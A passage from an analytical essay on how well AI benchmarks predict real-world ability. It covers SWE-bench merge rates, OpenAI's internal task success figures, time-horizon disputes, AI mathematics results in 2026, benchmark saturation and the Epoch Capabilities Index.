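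A larger study applied the same idea to SWE-bench Verified, for a time one of the main tests of AI programming. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, it consists of 500 reported issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the project's code and writes a change. The issue counts as solved if the agent's change passes tests taken from the change people originally made.

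Passing the tests is easier than persuading a project's maintainers, the people who run it, to merge a change into the official code. The Decoder reports that Parker Whitfill and three colleagues at METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written changes. Because maintainers disagree and sometimes reject good work, the researchers also had them review human-written changes and adjusted for the results. About half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. According to daily.dev, the merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score, and the reasons for rejection included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failures of the core function.

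METR (2026) does not treat the gap between test scores and merge rates as a fundamental limit. The agents, which date from mid-2024 to late 2025, got only one attempt, while a human developer would normally receive comments and try again. A company that lets an agent revise its work might close much of the gap, though each round of comments would take some of the maintainer's time. The study also found weaker evidence that merge rates had been improving more slowly than test scores. If that is right, test scores overstate both how well agents do in real work and how fast they are improving at it.

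OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 for different reasons, which Baker (2026), in *Passing tests are not enough*, identifies as contamination and test design. Models had seen some of the problems during training (contamination), which raises scores. Faulty tests can lower them. OpenAI explains that a project's developers write tests to check a particular change, often after a long discussion that the agent never sees, so a correct solution that works differently can fail. Speech recognition had the same problem with strict scoring when a program marked "I'm" wrong because the reference had "I am".

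Some of the benchmark's flaws made agents look better than they were, and others made them look worse. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel, and a forecaster couldn't correct the score without knowing the size of each.

Cognition, which sells coding agents, has since tried to measure acceptance directly. Its *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best in its comparison. This score isn't comparable to the one half in METR's study, because METR counted only changes that had already passed the tests and Cognition used a newer set of tasks. The benchmark measures something closer to what a software team wants, and it will remain useful as long as its grades match what real maintainers would decide.

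### OpenAI's record of its own tasks

The most direct evidence comes from inside an AI company. OpenAI's researchers give agents real assignments all day, and the company estimates how many the agents complete without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the November figures:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
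| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success doubled in one group and nearly tripled in the other within seven months. By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March.

The kind of task affected the success rate at least as much as its length did. From August to mid-October, the estimated success rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A single time horizon for "research work" would hide this difference, just as a single word error rate would hide the difference between transcribing audiobooks and transcribing dinner parties.

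OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate to agents, so the increase in these estimates isn't purely a gain in ability. This could bias the estimates in either direction. If people learn to delegate only what agents are good at, success rises even if the agents don't improve. If people give better agents harder work, success rises less than ability does. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), suggests that the second was happening, since researchers increasingly delegated longer and higher-level tasks.

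For its September report, OpenAI had an AI system read the sessions, estimate how long a person would have needed and decide whether the agent had succeeded, leaving out cases where the outcome was unclear. In that data, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison. In the November table, an agent that needs a hint halfway through counts as a failure, though the researcher may well consider it a success.

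### Is the gap really 33-fold?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses these data to argue that forecasts based on time horizons are badly wrong. He finds that, at 80% success, the horizon implied by benchmarks is 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. The horizons forecast in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast, are 111 and 114 times as long. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts required.

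His figures put OpenAI's 80% horizon at around 12 minutes. That seems shockingly short beside a test result of a working week, so it is worth checking against the two rows of OpenAI data above. Each row can stand for a single task length, 2.8 hours for the shorter group and 5.7 hours for the longer one (the geometric midpoints). METR's formula then gives:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
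| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, so his reading of OpenAI's data looks about right. But the table also shows that the trend depends heavily on choosing 80%. At that level there was hardly any progress in seven months, while at 50% the horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months. The 80% figures are also less reliable, because they describe tasks of about a quarter of an hour and the data only cover tasks of two hours or more.

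Much of the criticism of Naam's comparison concerns how he obtained the benchmark figures. METR had not measured all the models, so he estimated their horizons from ECI, an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Every such conversion adds error, and this one extends to models stronger than most of those it was based on. The gap can also be estimated without the conversion. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a work week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it is about 18 times as long as the 2.2 hours above. This comparison is also rough, because OpenAI's staff were using a mixture of models, but it suggests that the conversion doesn't explain most of the gap.

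Another objection is that some real assignments are impossible. A researcher may ask for an unachievable speed-up, or forget to give the agent access to a file. METR removes such tasks from its test when it finds them, but they still occur in real work. They matter a great deal at high success rates. If 20% of assignments were impossible, even a perfect agent could complete at most 80%, and its 80% horizon would be close to zero.

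We can estimate the size of the effect from the same October data. If one assignment in five were impossible, agents would have completed 57.5% of the possible ones in the shorter group and about 44% in the longer group. Their 80% horizon on possible tasks would then be about 44 minutes instead of 16. This large correction still makes the horizon less than three times as long, whereas Naam's gap is 33-fold. The uncorrected figure is also arguably the right one for forecasting, since an employer wants to know how often delegated tasks will succeed, whatever the reason for failure.

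Task selection is harder to deal with. OpenAI's researchers don't give agents a random sample of their work, and METR's tasks are not a random sample of anything either. METR also measures human time using contractors who start with no knowledge of the project, while OpenAI's September report mentions only the time a human would take. In a small comparison in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make changes to METR's own code as the people who maintained it. If OpenAI means the time of an engineer who knows the code, the 2.2 hours above could equal 11 to 40 hours of a contractor's time, which could explain much or even all of the 18-fold gap.

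Naam is therefore right that benchmark horizons are far longer than those in the companies' own data, and OpenAI agrees that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. But the 33-fold gap may largely reflect whose time is counted, and the claim that real-world progress is slow is also uncertain. If the gap stayed constant and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, real work would lag the benchmark by only about 18 months. The lag would grow if performance on real work kept improving more slowly than performance on the benchmark, but seven months of data from one company is too little to tell whether it will.

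### Projects far longer than the horizon

Some projects from 2026 seem to be counterexamples. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to another programming language in 11 days with one engineer supervising. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code. In *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), Engineer's Codex reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer led most of the work with a team's support. The engineer estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and thought the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

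A team of five works roughly 10,000 hours in a year, or 250 working weeks. Anyone who treated a one-week horizon as the limit on what people could do with agents would have ruled out such a project.

METR counts a task as long only if nobody can easily split it into independent parts. A thousand one-hour problems are still one-hour problems, and the time horizon was never meant to limit how many of them an agent can complete. A software rewrite is unusually easy to split. The old program already defines what the new one should do, often down to the smallest detail, and engineers can compare the two piece by piece. When an agent makes a mistake, the comparison can expose it before much else depends on it. A person also decides on the order of work and steps in when something goes wrong. The project is therefore much like thousands of METR's own tasks, which have clear goals and automatic checks.

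People also write about the rewrites that succeeded, and there is no count of those that failed. Broader evidence comes from Epoch AI, which examined 7,524 changes that about 500 contributors made to OpenAI's public Codex project between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to make each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's output would have taken that engineer more than 24 hours. The AI models' estimates could be too high, and the code belongs to a company whose staff are exceptionally good at using agents. But no one can do more than 24 hours of unaided work in a day, so on those days at least, the contributors had a great deal of help.

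## Did reasoning tests predict what AI could do in mathematics?

In August 2021, the best AI system solved 6.9% of the problems in MATH, a collection of mathematics contest questions. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

Between those dates, AI systems mastered one harder test after another, and the ability carried over to research. Most forecasters far underestimated this progress. But results on even the hardest tests poorly predicted what share of open problems AI would solve.

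### Contest problems, the Olympiad and FrontierMath

The MATH scores in the table come from *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) and its sequel, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). Most of the others come from *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026), a lecture by a mathematician who helped write problems for FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. The September 2025 figure comes from *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026).

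| Date | Test | Best AI result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | MATH | 6.9% |
| June 2022 | MATH | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | MATH | 69.6% |
| July 2024 | International Mathematical Olympiad | 28 of 42 points (silver) |
| Late 2024 | FrontierMath, at launch | 2% |
| July 2025 | International Mathematical Olympiad | 35 of 42 points (gold) |
| September 2025 | FrontierMath | 24.8% |
| October 2025 | FrontierMath Tier 4, its hardest part | about 10% |
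| Summer 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 90% |

MATH questions have short answers that a program can compare with a known solution. The Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school students, has six new problems and requires written proofs, so a lucky guess earns little credit. But the organisers know that each problem has a solution and that a gifted teenager can find it in a few hours.

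FrontierMath goes far beyond school mathematics. Its Tier 4 problems would occupy a professional mathematician or a very gifted graduate student. According to He, each answer must be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits, which makes blind guessing hopeless and means nobody has to read a proof. A model could still reach the right number without being able to show why it was right.

All three tests leave out two parts of research. The solver knows that an answer exists, and somebody else has chosen the question.

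FrontierMath also had a conflict of interest. OpenAI paid for the test and had access to nearly all its problems and solutions, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025). Epoch AI, which runs the test, withheld 50 problems from OpenAI, and OpenAI verbally agreed not to train on the others. The conflict was a fair reason to discount OpenAI's early scores, but it matters less now that Anthropic's models also score about 90% and AI has solved problems whose answers nobody knew.

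### What people forecast

Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group created MATH, set up a forecasting contest in August 2021. Forecasters competed for prize money by predicting the best score on each of four AI tests in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They predicted 12.7% for MATH in June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%, so the gain was more than seven times as large as they expected.

Google released that result on the day the forecasts came due, and a day later it would not have counted. But the forecasters had also predicted that scores would not pass 50% until 2025, and an unlucky release date can't explain an error of three years. Steinhardt had thought even 50% by 2025 surprisingly high, and at least one person had told the group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

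The contest website limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may have made some predictions too narrow. Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that scores would be above 50.3% by 2026.

Forecasters had almost no trend to extend in 2021, because researchers had tested few models on MATH. A reader of Steinhardt's report suggested looking at how scores on other tests had changed soon after their release. On one language test, LAMBADA, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. That history would have justified a much wider forecast range for MATH.

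In the same contest, however, the forecasters overestimated progress on a test of whether image recognisers could withstand deliberate attempts to fool them.

Predictions improved once people had seen the jump. In July 2022, Steinhardt estimated the next year's MATH score by listing possible sources of improvement and how much each might add. The actual score, 69.6%, fell near the middle of his range, and the crowd forecast on Metaculus was about as accurate. Steinhardt had forgotten that later models would train on more data, but most of the improvements he listed did happen.

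The Olympiad surprised people more. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from specialists and from "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with what happened:

| Outcome | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
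| The score that AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |

Better language models caused both results, so the two mistakes are not independent. But they still show that a good record in forecasting elections or wars helped little here. Across all 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend, although many of those questions concerned things that change slowly.

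A few people's forecasts were closer. He recalls that in 2020 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy predicted that machines would surpass people at proving theorems by 2030, because computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s. Mathematicians took the prediction for a joke, since it rested on two data points, but he now considers it conservative.

Surprises continued after the Olympiad gold. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) explains why the result did not seem to imply research ability. Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, so it was reasonable to doubt that skill at them would transfer to research. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) covers its writer's January 2026 prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By August, the writer thought the prediction had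 failed, but then checked and found the case less clear.

### The research results of 2026

In May, ten months after the Olympiad gold, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. It used methods from algebraic number theory that specialists on the problem did not usually try. In July, Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions.

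In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, but Awan (2026) points out in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* that human research came first. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI to prove a stronger result that needs no outside force.

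On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture means that, for many optimisation problems, finding an answer even slightly better than a standard method gives is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Another proof shows that random choices add no power to a computer with very little memory. The mathematician Tim Santens had considered another of the results "complete science fiction" (Proofs and Prompts, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, 2026).

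Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to a given number can differ from a standard estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checkers within a day.

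Famous examples can mislead because people remember successes. In August, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) proposed counting solutions to problems on existing lists, and found that AI had probably sped up mathematics but that the effect was hard to measure. djbinder (2026) has since made a broader count in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The annual rate was 16 times that of the best previous year, when four were resolved.

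AI did not succeed mainly by finding counterexamples, which might take more searching than insight. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share at 21% for OpenAI's October release.

### Solving 90% of a test and 3% of another

From the Tier 4 scores, He concludes that AI can solve a typical well-defined research problem 90% of the time. The results on open problems don't support this:

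| Problems | Conditions | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Answer known to the test's makers | about 90% |
| FrontierMath open problems | 49 problems, human help allowed | 20% |
| OpenAI's October list | About 4,000 problems | 9%, partly or fully |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 problems, no human help, $300 each | 3% |

Every Tier 4 problem has a known solution, so existing methods must be enough. An open problem can look equally difficult but may need a method that nobody has. Such problems are often open because good mathematicians have tried and failed to solve them.

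The 20% consists of ten solutions, five by AI alone and five by people working with AI. Problems that the proposers had graded "moderately interesting" were solved more often than those graded a "solid result" (6 of 22 against 2 of 18). But one of the three potential breakthroughs was also solved, so the grades were only a rough guide to which problems would be solved.

The lowest figure comes from *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, which gave five models the same 68 problems, budget and software. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, chose the 68 for their interest and difficulty from 652 that were still open in August 2026. AI systems had already solved some of the easier Erdős problems by then, so the test probably understates what AI could do on the original list, just as a test of only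 the noisiest recordings would understate a speech recogniser's accuracy in ordinary use.

Adamczewski and Bloom designed the test partly in response to Terence Tao, who had complained in a lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not". Companies also often left out how much a solution had cost and how much people had guided the model. OpenAI disclosed more in its October release, including how many problems the model had attempted. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 results as full solutions, or about 6% of everything the model tried. Within four days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. The success rate in its previous announcement had been 45%, so the rate clearly depends a great deal on the choice of problems.

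A low success rate can still transform a field, so the number of solutions matters more than the percentage when forecasting the effect on mathematics. Six per cent of 4,000 is over 200 full solutions, and OpenAI released them all on a single day.

The tests were also little help in predicting when AI would begin to produce research results. The best score on Tier 4 was only about 10% in October 2025, seven months before the unit distance result. Anyone who waited for AI to master FrontierMath before expecting it to solve important open problems would have waited too long.

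### Why the doubts of 2024 did not foretell this

In 2024 there was good reason to suspect that high scores came from memory. One popular test, GSM8K, consists of school word problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of about a thousand new problems of the same kind. Several families of models scored noticeably lower on GSM1k, which suggests that they had partly memorized the old test, although the strongest models scored only slightly lower.

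In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) changed the names and numbers in existing problems. Models' accuracy fell when only the numbers changed, and fell by as much as 65% when the researchers added an irrelevant remark, for example that five of the kiwis somebody had picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted those five. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, also lost accuracy, but less than most.

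These studies were right about the models they tested. A person who understands subtraction does not usually subtract kiwis from a total because they are small. But the results applied only to the models of that date, and the methods soon changed. He credits the later progress to models that spend longer on each question, use other software, check one another's work, and train on problems where a program can verify the result.

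Later models also passed a harder version of the same check. The Olympiad problems of July 2025 were new, so no model could have memorised them, and the models had to write out proofs. Doubts remain about tests that ask only for a final answer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* argues that a model can reach the right answer by recognising a pattern or taking a shortcut. A computer-checked proof, by contrast, is valid however the model found it.

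The reworded problems also measured something that matters less in research, which is how often a model is right at the first attempt. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a correct proof each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. Then

chance of at least one correct proof in n attempts = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each problem on a test every time it tries. It would score about 1% if the test allowed one answer per question, but with 300 independent attempts it would have about a 95% chance of solving a given problem at least once. If a checker rejects the wrong attempts automatically, they use only computing time.

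In practice, a model's attempts at the same problem are not independent. If the problem needs an idea that the model never comes up with, 300 attempts are no better than one. This may be why four of the five models solved none of the Erdős problems.

### A checker that works without the answer

Automatic checking is probably the main reason ability carried over so well. Reinforcement learning depends on it, and it is also available in research, where a model can write a proof, use the checker's feedback on which step failed, and try again. The proof checker Lean tests each step against the rules of logic, so it works just as well on unsolved problems. Speech recognition has no similar check. Reference transcripts exist only in the test, and a recogniser usually gets no signal when it mishears a caller.

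Even so, MATH and FrontierMath did not test this directly, because they can only score problems with known answers. They were useful as signs that models were getting better at mathematics in general. The tests that required proofs were the closest to research. In June 2026, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI answers to First Proof, a set of ten research problems. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that four AI systems together received passing grades on seven of the ten. Tests like this are small because each proof takes people so long to check.

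Lean removes much of that work, but someone still has to check that the statement in the code is the one mathematicians care about. Lean also depends on a library of definitions, which has gaps. As of January 2026, it lacked the Bessel function, which physicists use constantly. AI is now filling such gaps quickly. In 2024, a team under Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College began translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a job that He says should have taken most of a decade. Claude finished its own version in 11 days.

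### Choosing questions and understanding answers

People chose the problems in all of these tests. They also chose the problems for the 372 results in October, when OpenAI gave the model its list, and they chose the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge also steered the search for that proof, starting from a simpler setting. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

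Yang-Hui He and colleagues proposed the Birch test of whether AI can find good mathematical questions. It is named after Bryan Birch, who helped discover a famous conjecture by studying computer output in the 1960s. To pass, an AI must produce a conjecture without human help, and the conjecture must be precise enough to state and interesting and difficult enough for mathematicians to work on. By autumn 2026, no major conjecture had met all three conditions. A pattern in data about elliptic curves, which He and three colleagues found using machine learning, came closest. Number theorists are still working on it, but it failed the first condition because people guided the discovery throughout.

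A checker can't help much here or with the judgement tasks on which METR found models much weaker. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, told Aaronson that mathematics could become "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI could check and carry out. That would be true only while people remain better than AI at having the ideas, and no published test measures whether they are.

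Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis quotes the mathematician William Thurston as saying that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. When Aaronson wrote, a day after the October release, people appeared to understand almost none of the proofs. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof but gave up on the result, which ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

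## What can a forecaster learn from a test that is nearly solved?

In 2025, the five best AI models scored between 98.2% and 99.2% on MATH-500, which consists of 500 problems from the MATH set of contest questions. Four years earlier, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The new scores are good evidence that models can solve such problems, but they give a forecaster almost no help in deciding which of the five is best at mathematics or predicting how the next model will do on something harder.

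### How common is saturation?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a test saturated if the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are approaching the highest score the test seems to allow. If the scores are that close but not approaching the limit, the test has stagnated, and better models may separate again later. The definition doesn't include human performance, because a test can still separate models after all of them have overtaken people.

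The researchers examined 60 text-only tests of language models, drawn mainly from developers' own reports and from widely cited papers. For each test, they compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The standard error estimates how much the gap could vary by chance because the test has a limited number of questions. If the gap is small compared with the standard error, the index is close to 1. On MATH-500, the gap is 1 point and the estimated standard error is 3.4 points, so R is about 0.3 and the index is 0.92.

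By this measure, 29 of the 60 tests were saturated, and older tests were more saturated on average. Epoch AI says tests tend to saturate within one to three years.

The exact share depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated the standard error. They used the square root of the number of questions, to stop a few enormous tests from dominating, so they in effect treated MATH-500 as if it had 22 questions. With all 500, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the index would fall to 0.14, which they class as low saturation, even though a gap of 1 point would still not be statistically significant. When they used the full number of questions for every test, the order of the tests stayed much the same, but only 18% of them stayed in the same band out of five.

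The index also does not depend on how high the scores are. LiveBench, whose makers regularly update the questions, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Some of the 29 tests may therefore have stagnated.

Akhtar and colleagues report that tests written by experts resisted saturation better, while keeping the test data private made no difference. The evidence for both findings is thin, because only four of the 60 tests were private and the expert-written tests differed in age from the others. When the researchers analysed all the properties together, age and number of questions predicted saturation most consistently, and larger tests were less saturated. Part of the effect of size comes from the formula, since more questions mean a smaller standard error.

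Still, keeping a test secret might not prevent saturation. Private recordings stop a speech recogniser from learning the mistakes in a particular set of transcripts, but they don't stop recognisers from improving. If models can do everything a test requires, they will get nearly everything right whether or not they have seen the questions.

### What a near-perfect score hides

LibriSpeech, the audiobook test on which leading recognisers had a word error rate of 1.4% by about 2024, illustrates three problems.

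First, a nearly solved test hides further progress. Whisper and the older wav2vec 2.0 both had an error rate of 2.7% on the easier part of LibriSpeech, but Whisper made fewer than half as many errors on other tests. Anyone who followed only LibriSpeech would have missed that improvement. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off in designing benchmarks that leads to this problem. A designer with 1,000 questions can make them all similarly difficult, which measures ability precisely but only over a narrow range. Varying the difficulty covers a wider range but leaves fewer questions at each level, so the results are noisier.

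Second, mistakes in the reference transcripts add to the measured error rate, as they did on Switchboard, so even a perfect recogniser would appear to make errors. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the words in LibriSpeech's transcripts were wrong. Two recognisers with measured error rates of 1.4% and 1.2% would then have true rates of about 0.4% and 0.2%. The second would make about half as many errors, even though their scores differ by only 0.2 percentage points.

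Broken tasks have the same effect on tests of AI agents, and METR (2026) points out that they could make a test saturate at 98%.

Third, the few remaining failures may be the ones that matter in use. An error rate of 1.4% means about one wrong word in 71, and the rate is the same whether those words are "the" and "and" or people's names. Small improvements near a perfect score can also have large effects on long tasks. If an agent must complete 100 independent steps without a mistake, raising its success rate on each step from 98% to 99% increases its chance of finishing from 13% to 37%.

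Researchers can sometimes learn more from a saturated test by measuring something other than accuracy. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* examines CORE-Bench, a test of AI agents, and finds that reliability, efficiency and performance on unfamiliar tasks still provide useful information after accuracy has saturated. The study also found faults in the test's construct validity (how well it measures the ability people take it to measure) and produced a corrected version.

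### Why scores have no natural scale

If one person gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics. But as Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability*, it would be absurd to conclude that the first is 50% better. Adding ten easy questions that both can answer would change the scores to 16 and 14 out of 20, shrinking the lead from 50% to 14% even though neither person's ability had changed.

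Equal differences in score need not represent equal differences in ability either. Going from 90% to 95% halves the number of errors, while going from 50% to 55%, also a 5-point gain, removes only a tenth of them. To say whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down, a forecaster needs a scale on which equal steps represent equal differences in ability, as equal steps on a thermometer represent equal differences in temperature.

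### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to build such a scale. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 tests, so that it can compare models over periods longer than any single test lasts. The basic equation is

score = σ(α(C − D))

The symbols mean the following:

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the test's difficulty. A model whose capability equals D scores 50%.
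- α is the slope, which sets how quickly the score rises as capability increases.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%.

With α = 1, the equation gives these scores:

| C − D | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Raising a score from 50% to 73% takes about one unit of capability, and so does raising it from 88% to 95%, though the first gain is 23 points and the second only 7. A larger α makes the curve steeper, so scores climb faster. Epoch AI notes that a steep curve suggests a test will saturate quickly, while a shallow one can separate models over a wider range.

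Tests can be placed on a common scale if some models have been run on more than one of them. Suppose that α is 1 for two tests and that model A scores 88% on the first and 50% on the second. The second test must be two units harder. If model B has been run only on the second test and scored 73%, it is one unit more capable than A, and the equation predicts that it would score 95% on the first. Epoch's program does this for all the models and tests at once, looking for the values of C, D and α that best fit the scores.

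The published index uses arbitrary units, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). GPT-5 is therefore not 15% more capable, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), found that capability rose in roughly a straight line over time, even though the calculation did not use dates.

### Lewis's objection and the case for using the index

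In August 2026, Gregory Lewis argued that the steps on this scale are equal only because of the equation used. Another curve can fit the same scores about as well. He cites the Epoch paper's comparison of the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The two explained almost the same share of the variation in scores, 0.864 and 0.868. But on the straight line, the step from 50% to 73% is more than three times as large as the step from 88% to 95%.

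The choice between a logistic curve and a straight line affects forecasts near the ceiling. If a model scored 50% last year and 73% this year, and capability grows by the same amount again, the logistic curve predicts 88% next year and the straight line predicts 96%. The logistic forecast therefore implies three times as many errors.

Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem for the overall picture, because ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order. He is more worried that people design tests to separate the models available at the time. The index rose faster from mid-2024, about when models trained to reason at length appeared. Around then, people also introduced many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning, which separated models more sharply than older tests did. Part of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from testing models on what they had just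 become good at. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, since a real acceleration would also fit it.

METR's time horizon has an obvious unit, but Lewis argues that it is no better as a measure of capability. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 more points on METR's tasks, so the same results form a fairly straight line when plotted as scores and an exponential curve when plotted as hours. He cites horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, and points out that this increase is larger than all the growth in the earlier history of AI. If hours measured capability directly, this one update would have been a bigger advance than everything before it.

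The best reply is that many uses of these scales do not require equal steps. Lewis himself accepts that rankings roughly hold. On *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a test of computer science research and development, AI agents ranked in almost the same order on an index modelled on Epoch's as they did by plain pass rate. *Frontier Lag*, an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, measured capability differences with ECI, and two of its main results had the same direction on two other scales. Neither check shows that the sizes of the differences are right.

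Trends can also be useful for forecasting something observable. Epoch can convert an ECI value back into an expected score on a particular test, which a forecaster can then compare with the actual result. It doesn't matter whether one unit represents a fixed amount of "true" capability, as long as the trend keeps predicting scores. The index gives much weaker support to claims that AI became twice as capable in a year or that progress in general is accelerating. For such broad questions, Lewis prefers economic indicators, such as what people will pay for an improved model, though he warns that these can also be hard to interpret.

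### Hardt on what benchmarks can establish

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt also trusts rankings more than scores. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should lock test data away, but they put it online and competed on it for years. The results should have been unreliable, yet the competition produced real progress.

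Hardt's *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) explains this by separating rankings from scores. A model's accuracy changes even between similar datasets, but the order of the models often stays the same. Researchers tested this with ImageNet, the image collection behind many advances of the 2010s. They built ImageNot, a collection of the same size but otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

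Hardt warns that this stability does not extend fully to language models. The designs in the ImageNot experiment all learned from the same data, whereas companies train language models on different and mostly undisclosed collections. A worse model can score higher because its training included more questions like those on the test. Hardt proposes training every model on the same practice material before testing it.

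When a benchmark merges many tasks into one ranking, adding weak models can change the order of the strongest ones. Hardt compares this to elections, where every method of combining voters' preferences has such problems.

Even a reliable ranking can show only that one method is better than another, not whether either is good enough for a given job or when one will be. Koyejo similarly argues in *Compass and certificate* that a benchmark can guide progress without certifying that a system is ready for use.

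### Cotra's forecast for 2026

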